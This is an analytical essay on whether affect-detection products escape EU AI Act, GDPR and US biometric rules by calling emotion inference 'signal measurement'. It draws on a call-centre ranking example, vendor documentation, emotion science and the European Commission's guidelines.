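# Whether Describing Emotion Inference as Signal Measurement Escapes Privacy and AI Regulation

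## How affect detection works and what the measurement claim says

Affect detection is the automated processing of data about a person to obtain information about their feelings or moods. The data can be written text, recorded speech, images of the face and body, or physiological signals such as the electrical activity of the heart. Affect detection is part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) reports that the results inform decisions in marketing, healthcare, border control and education. It also describes call-centre software that advises an agent to show more empathy because the customer seems angry.

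Some companies that sell such systems advertise them as emotion recognition. Others say their product measures signals, expressions or patterns of behaviour, and disclaim any knowledge of what the person feels. This difference matters legally because several EU and US rules apply only to systems that infer emotions, or only to certain kinds of bodily data. Those rules may not cover a company that can describe its product as a measuring instrument.

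Signal measurement means reporting an observable quantity, such as pitch, heart rate or the movement of a facial muscle, with no claim about what the person feels. Emotion inference means assigning a feeling or mood to a person from measured signals. A single product can do both within a fraction of a second, so anyone testing a maker's description has to look at the steps between the signal and the product's output.

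### From the microphone to the ranking

Supervisors at a call centre might use a voice-analysis tool to help rank their staff, and use the ranking to decide who gets a bonus or a warning. The tool processes the agent's side of each call. Its maker offers three versions. For the same ten seconds of speech, version A outputs "pitch up 22%, loudness up 6 dB", version B outputs "vocal tension 0.8" and version C outputs "frustrated 0.82".

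All three start with a sensor, here the microphone in the agent's headset, which turns changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers. Software cuts the stream into short frames and computes features from each one. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. A program can estimate it by sliding a copy of the waveform along the original until the two match; the length of the shift is the duration of one vibration. An agent who usually speaks at 200 vibrations per second and now speaks at 244 has raised her pitch by 22%, or about three and a half semitones. A change in loudness is measured in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two sound pressures, so an increase of 6 dB means the pressure has roughly doubled.

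Cameras and wearables supply other features. The usual vocabulary for faces is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed in the 1970s. It breaks facial movement into some 45 "action units", each tied to particular muscles. Unit 4 is a lowered brow, and unit 12 is a pulled-up lip corner. A common feature for the heart is heart-rate variability, the unevenness of the gaps between beats. One standard formula takes the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. Gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, which gives a variability of about 54 milliseconds.

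None of these numbers is a measure of emotion. *Facial expression analysis and machine learning for objective assessment of alcohol craving* (2025), a clinical study protocol, states that facial action units describe only visible muscle movements and have no direct tie to specific emotions. The study aims to estimate alcohol craving from facial expressions, so a clinic may use the same units as evidence about addiction that a company reads as sadness.

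Measurement still involves choices. "Up 22%" needs a baseline, which may be the agent's own monthly average, the first minute of the call or the team's average, depending on what the maker picks. Measured against the team's average, an agent with a naturally high voice would show a raised pitch all day. People also speak louder and higher in a noisy room. Such mistakes can cost an agent her bonus, but they are still measurement errors, and a second engineer with the same recording can find them.

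The next step is the model, a function that turns features into an output. Some models follow explicit rules. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) describes FaceReader, Affectiva Affdex and OpenFace, research tools that detect which action units are active and map the combination onto an emotion. A raised inner brow (unit 1), a lowered brow (unit 4) and lowered lip corners (unit 15) together count as sadness. FaceReader version 8 detects 20 units and uses them to derive six emotions, a neutral state, and values for pleasantness and arousal. An outsider can see where measurement ends and inference begins in a tool of this design, because the list of muscle movements is separate from the label "sadness".

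Other models go straight from the image of a face to an emotion category, without first listing muscle movements. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the emotion recogniser behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes course with the viewer's facial expressions. Their baseline is a small neural network of this kind. Nobody can pick out a value inside such a network and say that it stands for a lowered brow. The emotion category is the only output with a meaning, so a company that sells a network like this has no separate record of muscle movements to offer as its "measurement".

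The last steps attach a label and a score to the model's output, and someone then acts on the result.

| Step | In the call centre | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The headset records the agent | A better microphone |
| Features | Pitch 244 against a usual 200 | Recomputing from the recording |
| Model | Several features become one number | Comparing the number with the values it should predict |
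| Label | "Frustrated" | Asking the agent how she felt, or listeners how she sounded |
| Score | 0.82 | Counting how often clips with this score deserve the label |
| Decision | The agent drops in the ranking | Reviewing her actual work |

The recording is enough to settle a dispute about any step up to and including the features. To settle a dispute about the label "frustrated", someone has to ask the agent how she felt or ask other people for their impression. Measurement therefore ends at the features, and inference begins with the label. In a FACS tool, the boundary is between the action units and the emotion word. In an end-to-end network, it is somewhere inside the model, where it isn't visible.

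Version A is therefore a measurement and version C an inference, but version B is harder to classify. "Vocal tension" is a proxy label, an output name that avoids emotion words but can serve as evidence of a mental state. It can mean muscular effort in the larynx, which changes the sound of a voice, or it can mean that the agent is tense. If the maker computes 0.8 from the sound spectrum by a fixed formula, an engineer can verify it. If the maker trained a model to reproduce listeners' opinions about who sounds stressed, version B differs little from version C except in name.

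Even version A may only move the inference elsewhere. A supervisor who reads "pitch up 22%, loudness up 6 dB" will probably think that the agent lost her temper, and a ranking formula that deducts points for a raised voice builds in the same assumption. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) separates three things that regulation could address: the input and the conditions that elicit it, the attribution of a mental state to a person, and the use of that attribution in a decision. The software makes the attribution in version C, whereas in version A it happens, if at all, in the supervisor's head or in the ranking formula.

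### How vendors word the claim

Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition labels faces with terms from a fixed list, including HAPPY, ANGRY, CALM and FEAR, and gives each a confidence value from 0 to 100. An older Amazon notice about the service, still available in AWS Amplify's *Emotion*, a reference page for programmers, is a nearly pure example of the measurement claim. Amazon wrote there that the service determines only "the physical appearance of a person's face", not the person's "internal emotional state". For example, someone who pretends to be sad might not be sad.

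Amazon has since changed the first half of that notice and now calls the output "a prediction of an emotion based on a person's facial expressions" on its current reference page, AWS's *Emotion*. It kept the disclaimer about inner states and the example of a person pretending to have a sad face, and added that customers may not use the service in ways that violate the EU AI Act. Amazon no longer presents the label as only a description of appearance, and instead relies on a warning about accuracy and a restriction on use.

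Hume AI, which sells voice and expression models, offers on its sales page to "turn human expression into measurements your AI can use". An illustration there shows a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes, with scores of 0.68 for frustration and 0.34 for tiredness. Suggested uses include coaching sales staff and highlighting moments in job interviews "for closer review". Hume AI's *About the Science* describes the labels as "proxies for how people tend to label the underlying patterns of behavior" and says customers should not treat them as direct inferences of emotional experience. In *Myths About Emotion Science*, an episode of the company's podcast, chief executive Alan Cowen likewise called it a misconception that AI is being built to "measure our emotions".

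Hume AI closed an earlier version of its interface on June 14, 2026, but the product line continues. The current documentation, *Expression Measurement API*, lists 415 expression names and 190 voice attributes for speech, and 48 expressions and 27 visible descriptions for faces. Each score is a probability from 0 to 1. The suggested uses include to "route or monitor a live call", which is similar to the call-centre tool above. A customer who uses only the attribute "monotone" gets something like version B, while one who uses "frustration" gets version C described in terms of measurement.

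In the *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, part of the documentation for its retired interface, Hume AI warned customers that the scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". On the same page, it suggested converting the scores into text for a language model, with the sample sentence "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated". This conversion undoes the warning, because the language model receives a plain statement about a person without the caveats about proxies and perceivers.

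Microsoft, by contrast, withdrew emotion detection from general use. Its former Emotion API returned scores for anger, contempt, fear and other states, which Microsoft described as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire face-analysis functions that "purport to infer emotional states", along with those for gender, age, smile, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on June 21, 2022, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. Microsoft cited privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and said that the link between expression and emotional state does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. Head pose and facial landmarks (the positions of points such as the eyes and nose) stayed available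 without an application. Microsoft also kept the retired functions for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines suggested. It covered only the Azure Face services, as a group of researchers pointed out in Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*. Microsoft has since extended the restriction by contract. Version 2.0 of its code of conduct for business customers, from April 2025, forbids using its AI services to infer emotional states from facial expressions, facial movements or speech patterns. The same document exempts "position of mouth (e.g., smile or frown)" from its ban on inferring sensitive attributes, so the contract roughly follows the distinction between version A and version C. Microsoft's current *Transparency Note* for the Face service lists pose and landmarks among the available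 functions and advises against using face detection to infer emotions.

A newer Microsoft product makes that distinction harder to apply. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for Content Understanding, a service that extracts information from documents, audio and video, covers a function that uses generative models to describe faces. Microsoft restricts access to the function and lists "facial expression" among the attributes the descriptions can include. A description can stop at "the corners of the mouth point down" or go on to "he looks miserable". A lawyer could check a fixed list of labels for emotions, but whether free text names an emotion depends on the customer's instructions and on what the model happens to write.

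### What a scowl is worth as evidence

Vendors who disclaim knowledge of inner states have good scientific support. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the review on which most later criticism of emotion recognition is based. It tests what it calls the common view, that each emotion has a distinctive facial configuration from which an observer can diagnose it, against studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Some of these studies recorded how people move their faces during emotional episodes, and others examined which emotions people infer from faces. The participants included adults in the United States and other developed countries, adults in small, remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth.

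Barrett and colleagues judged the common view by three criteria. Reliability requires that people in a given emotional state usually make the same face. Specificity requires that they make this face in no other state. Generalizability requires that both hold across cultures and situations. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but too inconsistently to diagnose the state from the face. People may also scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

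The best-known figure from the review is how often people scowl when angry. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), where one of the five authors works, reported that the team had examined more than 1,000 published findings and that people scowl about 25% of the time on average when angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives a figure of 30% for adults in urban cultures. At either rate, a detector that equates anger with scowling misses at least 70% of angry moments.

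For a ranking tool the reverse question matters more: given a scowl, how likely is anger? The rule for this, Bayes' theorem, is

P(angry | scowl) = P(scowl | angry) × P(angry) / P(scowl).

Suppose an agent is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those, but also scowls in 10% of the other 900 because she is reading small print or thinking hard. Then 90 of her 115 scowls occur when she isn't angry, and a scowl indicates anger only about 22% of the time. The 10% rates for anger and for scowling without anger are invented for illustration. If she scowled in just 2% of the moments when she wasn't angry, the share of scowls that indicate anger would rise to 58%. The signal's usefulness thus depends on how often the person on camera scowls when not angry, which the tool's maker seldom knows.

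The review concerns faces, so its percentages do not apply to voices, though its general point probably does. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who study emotional expression, as writing that neither facial muscle actions nor vocal cues stand in "one-to-one correspondence" with experiences of emotion. The current dispute among scientists is about how much variation there is and where it comes from.

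Some evidence supports vendors of emotion inference. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Their facial movements predicted, with "remarkable accuracy", the average feeling each video provoked, and the movements had largely the same meaning across cultures. However, the prediction worked for averages over many viewers, and the study also found high variability between individuals. The result is encouraging for someone who wants to know whether an advertisement amuses people, but much less so for a supervisor who ranks one agent against another, because that requires accuracy about individuals.

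Actors also vary in the faces they make for the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotion categories. The actors' facial expressions were moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise, and viewers judged the same photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

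Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined this picture more than overturned it. The most useful addition for lawyers is *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025), which argues that research on facial expressions has conflated three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read the real emotion behind an expression, and how observers respond to its outward appearance regardless of what the person feels. Most studies have used posed faces, which can show what observers call "angry" but not whether they would recognise anger, since the person posing may have felt none.

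*Facial obstructions and baseline correction* reports that tools differ in the action units they detect and in the emotions they derive from them, and that these differences affect the results. Two products can therefore disagree about the same face. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a review, notes that a smile can signal happiness or approval. *More than just smiling* (2026) studied 22 positive emotions, using FACS to code facial movements. It measured feelings separately, by asking participants to rate how strongly they had felt each emotion from 1 to 7.

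All this supports a modest description of what affect detection can do. Lisa Feldman Barrett told Northeastern University that, under ideal conditions, companies can read "whether a face is conforming to a scowl or not", but not what the scowl means. The EU legislature recorded similar doubts in Recital 44 of the AI Act. A vendor who tells customers that a score does not reveal inner feelings is correct.

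The vendor's system still makes an inference even if that inference is weak or wrong, just as a medical misdiagnosis is still a diagnosis. The science shows that "frustrated 0.82" deserves little trust, but the score is still a statement about the agent rather than a measurement of pitch.

### Why a new name leaves the judgement in place

The way most of these models are trained is another reason not to rely on the label. A developer collects many short recordings and asks people to rate each one, for instance for how frustrated the speaker sounds. If x is a recording and y is its average rating, training adjusts the model f to bring f(x) as close as possible to y, typically by minimising the sum of the squared errors, (f(x) − y)², over all recordings. With enough data, the best such model gives any new voice roughly the average rating that people would give to voices that sound like it.

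The word "frustrated" appeared only in the raters' instructions and is not part of the formula. After training, the developer can call the output "frustrated", "vocal tension" or "dimension 17" without changing the model's parameters, its scores or the order of the supervisor's ranking. Version B's "vocal tension 0.8" could be version C's "frustrated 0.82", relabeled and rounded to one decimal place.

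Hume AI openly says that it trained the models behind its earlier interface on human ratings of intensity. In the Hume AI FAQ, the company explained that a score reflects how likely an average perceiver would be to describe an expression with that emotion term. Its sales page says that its training data come from a collection with more than one million human ratings, and it advertises the models' agreement with human judgment. A maker that tests its models' accuracy against people's emotion ratings has chosen to predict those ratings.

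A vendor can answer that the model then predicts what listeners would say and infers nothing about the speaker. In Dawel and colleagues' terms, it addresses the response to outward appearance, not the real emotion. This describes the score correctly. It also explains why the score reflects the raters' habits. If they tended to hear a certain accent as curt, agents with that accent would score higher for frustration on every call. But the system still applies an emotion judgement to a particular agent, because it automates the judgement of a crowd of raters. The supervisor will read the score as information about the agent, not as a prediction of how a panel would describe her voice.

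Even if a company sells an output with no emotion words in it, a customer could restore the emotion labels in an afternoon. Hume's earlier interface, for example, let customers build custom models on its embeddings, which are unlabelled internal values, and add their own labels, such as "confused" or "focused". Hume recommended using at least 20 files and about 10 examples per category.

The argument does not apply to a version A that computes pitch and loudness from the waveform, because that computation uses no emotion ratings. It also does not apply to a "vocal tension" score that the developer fitted to a physical quantity, such as measured muscle activity in the larynx. In both cases the developer has changed what the system produces, not just what it is called. The displayed name doesn't show whether this has happened, so an auditor would ask what the developer trained the model to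 predict and what data the developer used to check its accuracy.

### The escape argument in four premises

Vendors seldom set out their legal case in full. Put together from their notices and terms, it has four premises:

1. The system only measures. It reports observable signals or patterns and assigns no feelings to anyone.
2. The data are not biometric, because they identify nobody.
3. The output is not sensitive. A pitch value or a tension score reveals nothing that the law singles out for special protection.
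4. The maker does not intend emotion inference. If a customer draws conclusions about feelings, that is the customer's doing.

From these premises the vendor concludes that the rules on emotion recognition, biometric data and sensitive data do not apply. Legal definitions usually consist of several elements, and a regulator has to establish that a system meets all of them. A vendor who can disprove one element therefore escapes that definition, even if the rest of the argument fails.

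The premises also depend on different facts. Whether the system only measures depends on its training target and its output. Version A only measures, version C does not, and version B depends on how its maker built it. Whether the maker intends emotion inference depends on documents and marketing. Amazon's statement that its service "is not intended to be used" in breach of the AI Act is evidence against that intent, while Hume's offer to give applications "emotional intelligence" is evidence for it.

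The premises about identity and sensitivity have serious academic support, at least under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga point out that the GDPR's list of specially protected categories does not include emotion data. The list covers biometric data only when they are used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and on their reading, software that analyses a face or voice for emotion does not do this. They regard this as a gap in protection. But they also count heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance as health data, which the list does cover. The measurement claim may therefore weaken the position of a company that makes wearable sensors, because insisting that it records only physiology means describing its data as a kind that has special protection.

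How far the four premises support the conclusion depends on three bodies of law. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and use. It defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, treats such systems as high-risk, and prohibits emotion inference in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The GDPR applies to personal data processed by any technology, so it covers all three versions of the call-centre tool as long as the scores relate to an identifiable agent. It sets stricter conditions for health data and the other special categories. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. The Illinois biometric statute, the model for several others, requires consent before a company collects listed identifiers such as voiceprints and scans of face geometry, whether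 or not the company infers an emotion.

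## Detecting an expression and recognising an emotion in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the measurement claim depends mainly on Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions", and by its use of biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data covers an agent's voice even when nobody uses it to identify her, so the maker of the call-centre tool has to argue that the tool does not have that purpose.

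The verbs "identify" and "infer" cover different designs. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a system identifies an emotion when it compares a face or voice with an emotion that someone programmed in advance. It infers an emotion when it derives it through its own analysis, for example with a model that learned from data. A FACS tool that maps action units 1, 4 and 15 onto sadness therefore identifies the emotion, while an end-to-end network infers it. The Act covers both designs, so a maker cannot escape it by choosing one over the other.

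### One classification, three consequences

If a system meets the definition, its legal treatment depends on where it is used. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban binds the provider as well as the employer or school. Everywhere else the system is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and its provider has duties on risk management, documentation, data and human oversight. Article 50(3) also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to tell people that it is operating on them. A bank may therefore use such a system on its customers' faces if it and its supplier meet these duties, but not on its cashiers' to check whether they are cheerful.

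| Provision | Effect | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans emotion inference at work and in education | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Requires notice to the people exposed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III, point 1(c) | Makes all other emotion recognition high-risk | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |

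High-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of the four emotion provisions. Nor did it defer the existing prohibitions or, in general, the transparency duties, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

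Under a transitional rule in the amended Act, operators of a high-risk system already on the market by the postponed date of 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until the system's design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, the exemption covers every later unit of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Neither the postponement nor the transitional rule affects the bans in Article 5. At present, a vendor whose tool is used on customers gains little from claiming that it only measures signals, beyond avoiding a duty to notify them, but a vendor of a workplace tool needs that claim to escape a ban that has applied since February 2025.

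Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first exposure. The duty applies to both live analysis and later analysis of recordings. Deployers need only disclose that the system is in operation; data protection law governs disclosure of their reasons for using it. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. Police need not give notice where the law permits them to use such a system to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

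Under the same guidelines, a notice does not legalise a prohibited system, so the call centre could not make its system lawful by telling staff about it. The Commission also considers every emotion recognition system high-risk unless it is banned. Providers of other Annex III systems can sometimes claim an exemption, for instance because the software performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. A system that scores a person's emotions will nearly always do that. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to stay outside the definition of emotion recognition, since meeting it can trigger the ban, the high-risk rules and the duty to notify people.

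### The exclusion for readily apparent expressions

Most disputes will be about how to interpret two sentences in Recital 18. A recital explains the articles of an EU law and guides their interpretation, but is not itself binding. Recital 18 excludes the "mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" from emotion recognition. Its examples are a frown, a smile, movements of the hands, arms or head, a raised voice and whispering. The exclusion does not cover using any of these for "identifying or inferring emotions".

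The first half of this rule adds little to Article 3(39), because software that only reports a smile does not identify or infer an emotion anyway. The second half matters more, because it means a vendor cannot successfully defend a product by pointing to the sensor or the simplicity of the feature. The same smile detector can be a permissible measuring device in one product and the first stage of a banned system in another.

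The phrase "readily apparent" also limits who can rely on the recital. People nearby can hear a raised voice but can't see that the gaps between a colleague's heartbeats have become more even. The maker of a wristband that reports heart-rate variability therefore can't rely on the recital's list of harmless examples. It has to argue directly from Article 3(39) that the device infers no emotion, though that argument can succeed.

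It also does not help a vendor to show that its scores are weak evidence of real feelings. Article 3(39) requires that a system have the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions, but it does not require the inference to be correct. The legislature regulated these systems partly because they are unreliable, and Recital 44 lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among their main shortcomings. These are Barrett and colleagues' three criteria, and a footnote in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines refers to their review.

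### How the Commission applies the rule

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) both give the example of a television broadcaster that uses a device to count how often its presenters smile at the camera. Neither treats this as emotion recognition. By contrast, a supermarket that uses cameras to track its employees' happiness breaks the ban, according to the 2025 guidelines.

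Both employers film their staff and may use the same smile detector, but the broadcaster only counts smiles, while the supermarket infers how its cashiers feel. The broadcaster also has a reason to care about the smile itself, because viewers see it and it is part of the presenter's job. A call centre could say the same about a calm voice, so the broadcaster is the most useful example for the maker of version A.

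Detecting an expression is harder to distinguish from recognising an emotion when an employer looks for missing smiles. According to the European Commission, a system that infers from gestures, a frown or the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy, sad or angry towards customers is emotion recognition. Suppose a shop's software counts smiles and marks everyone below ten an hour as "unfriendly". The maker could describe this as applying a threshold to a count. A regulator would probably cite the Commission's warning that the prohibition "should not be circumvented by referring to attitudes", which covers software that identifies a person as showing an angry attitude. The 2026 draft repeats the warning for high-risk systems.

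That passage rules out the crudest kind of relabelling. However, "angry attitude" still contains an emotion word, and the Commission did not discuss labels such as "tension", "engagement" or "low rapport" there. The 2026 draft goes further with an example of police body-worn cameras. Their "automated behavioural pattern detection" flags an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait, posture, movement and face, to assess whether the person is likely to start a fight. Neither the output nor the product description names an emotion, but the Commission still classifies the cameras as emotion recognition, reasoning that they interpret physical cues to infer an emotional or mental state, in this case anger.

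The Commission's example comes closer than any other official one to rejecting the measurement claim outright, but its reasoning is open to challenge. Posture is a readily apparent expression, and a fight is behaviour. Some people attack without anger, and a frightened person may take up a fighting posture without wanting to hit anyone. The product only flags a posture and estimates what will happen next, and the Commission added the anger to the example. Even if a maker won this point, the definition also covers inferring intentions, and predicting that someone is about to attack looks very much like that. The Commission would have had an easier case if it had based the example on intention.

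The draft treats voices the same way as faces. Its high-risk examples include call-centre software that evaluates customers' vocal tone, pitch and volume to gauge how satisfied they are. Version A reports two of those three features. The call-centre software is high-risk because it then derives satisfaction, which Recital 18 lists as an emotion. It remains high-risk even if the call centre only wants statistics or a signal for when to hand an angry caller to a human agent.

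The draft also discusses a system for game developers that tracks players' body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gazes to detect when they are excited or frustrated. Another system tracks the same four things in drivers to detect whether they are falling asleep. The European Commission classifies the first system as high-risk but not the second, although a vendor's description of the sensors would not distinguish them.

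The 2025 guidelines similarly allow an institution to use software that tracks a student's point of fixation during an examination to detect unauthorised material, because the software does not identify or infer emotions. If it also detects arousal or anxiousness, the ban applies. The same distinction applies to software that detects students talking to each other during an online lecture. Exam software that falls outside Article 5(1)(f) is still regulated, because Annex III separately lists monitoring students for prohibited behaviour as a high-risk use.

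Aggregation can take a system outside the rules, but only if the system does not score individuals first. The 2025 guidelines exclude crowd control that analyses the general noise and mood level of a place, because it does not infer any particular person's emotion. The 2026 draft includes a concert system that screens individual voices, faces and movements and then reports that the mood in one part of the stadium is turning aggressive. Security staff may see the same coloured map in both cases, but only the second system scores individuals to produce it. The draft also treats a smartwatch that estimates its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result.

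### How much weight the examples carry

None of these examples binds a court. The European Commission calls them "merely indicative", requires a case-by-case assessment, and acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 99 of the Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set rules on penalties. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), also expects market surveillance authorities to use the high-risk guidelines as a benchmark.

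The high-risk guidelines are also still a draft, which the Commission issued on 19 May 2026 and opened for comments until 23 June. A companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), announced further consultation with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before adoption. The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the examples of the police cameras, the concert and the smartwatch will remain in it. The smiling presenter, the tired driver and the warning about attitudes are more settled because they were already in the 2025 guidelines.

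The transparency guidelines refer to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system" and call the examples there "equally relevant" to the duty to inform. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, provided that the transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, last updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted and offers translations. A deployer who wants to know whether to put up a notice therefore has finished transparency guidelines that depend on examples in the high-risk guidelines, which are apparently unfinished.

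Vendors and employers have reason to be as careful with the permissive examples in the Commission's 2025 guidelines as with the strict ones. The guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition on its employees for personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect assessment or promotion. Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court that reads it literally could find against an employer who followed the Commission's advice.

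### Fatigue, stress and attention

Recital 18 also excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue". The standard case is a tired pilot or lorry driver. The exclusion makes sense for preventing accidents, but the recital mentions that purpose only as an example and does not require it. Under this wording, an employer who scored agents' voices for fatigue and ranked them by the result would be inferring a physical state, not an emotion, so Article 5(1)(f) would not prohibit the practice.

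The maker of version B could therefore call the output "vocal fatigue 0.8". The new name would be accurate only if the score tracked fatigue, which the maker could test against hours awake or reaction times. Even a model that tracks fatigue may confuse it with emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that pain and fatigue produce expressions that can be mistaken for emotions. It adds that the Commission did not distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves the status of mood detection unclear.

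Illness causes a similar difficulty. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited. Depression is an illness, so these statements are consistent only if the Commission assumes that software detects depression by inferring sadness or some other emotion. A vendor could dispute that assumption if its model diagnosed depression directly from pauses in speech.

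Stress is harder to classify because it is both a bodily reaction and a feeling. Employers can already buy products that measure it. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), a legal blog post, describes tools that derive stress from physiological parameters, attention and energy levels from brain data, and job engagement from communication patterns such as time spent interacting. Recital 18 lists none of these states, but its list is open-ended, and the European Commission wants the concept of emotions "understood in a wide sense".

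The Commission's remarks on stress support two readings. In one passage, it states that employers may not use devices for "measuring anxiety based on measured stress levels". Stress is the signal there and anxiety the emotion, so a vendor who reports only "stress 70" could claim not to have inferred an emotion. In another, the Commission rejects health and safety as a justification for the general monitoring of stress levels at work, which it would not need to do if stress monitoring were outside the ban. The second passage probably reflects the Commission's view better, at least for a score that a manager would take as showing how an employee feels, as opposed to a plain heart-rate reading.

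Boredom is easier to classify as an emotion. The recital doesn't list it either, but the Commission treats measuring employees' boredom as banned, and few people would deny that boredom is a feeling.

The examples involving attention are hard to reconcile. A school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention", but it may track where they look during an exam. The draft high-risk guidelines exclude from the definition a car system that detects when a driver "loses focus". The distinction between observing where someone looks and judging whether they are attentive could explain the school examples but not the driver one, because losing focus is also a judgement about someone's mind. The driver system seems to fall outside the definition because of its link with drowsiness and sudden illness. The Commission may also have mentioned attention in the school example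 only because it came together with interest.

A vendor of an "engagement" score for classrooms is therefore likely to face legal problems, while the same score on a lorry's dashboard may be acceptable. The law firm Hogan Lovells also advises care over whether an inferred state counts as an emotion or intention. The definition applies to all sectors, so it is awkward that the answer may differ between two products with the same output, and this leaves room for argument until a court rules.

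### The medical and safety exception

A vendor whose system counts as emotion recognition may try to rely on the exception in Article 5(1)(f) for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with a CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU product rules. General well-being, motivation and job satisfaction do not qualify. Safety means the protection of life and health, so a shop cannot use the risk of theft or fraud to justify monitoring its cashiers' emotions.

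Employers also have to show an explicit need, which the Commission would assess objectively against the medical or safety purpose, not the company's convenience. They must check whether a less intrusive method would do. The use must be limited in time, scale and the number of people covered, and the employer may not use the data for anything else. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion on the particular use as one possible safeguard.

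Employers may still use emotion recognition, for example, to help an employee with autism understand colleagues or to improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. They may also measure stress or lack of concentration where it poses a specific danger, for instance to someone who operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to assess performance. The call-centre tool meets neither condition, because a frustrated agent endangers nobody and the supervisor wants the score to assess performance.

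Parts of this reading go beyond the text. Neither Article 5(1)(f) nor the sentence on the exception in Recital 44 mentions a CE mark, and a court could accept a broader idea of "medical reasons". Member states can also narrow the exception, because the Act lets them keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers. The Commission mentions a possible national ban on medical emotion recognition at work.

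An employer who relies on the exception accepts that the system infers emotions and takes on all the conditions just described, but an employer who relies on the exclusion for physical states does neither. A company that monitors its crane drivers will therefore prefer to call the measured state "fatigue" wherever it plausibly can, even if the exception would probably cover the monitoring.

### Whether inferring intentions at work is banned

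The definition in Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The difference matters for software that estimates from an agent's voice whether she is about to resign, or from a cashier's movements whether he is planning to steal. If the ban also covers intentions, such a tool is illegal in a workplace. If it doesn't, the tool is high-risk, and an employer could lawfully use it under this part of the Act.

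The European Commission argues that, for consistency, the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This reading would hurt vendors by extending the ban to intentions, but help them by limiting it to inferences from biometric data, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions neither. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban extends to intentions.

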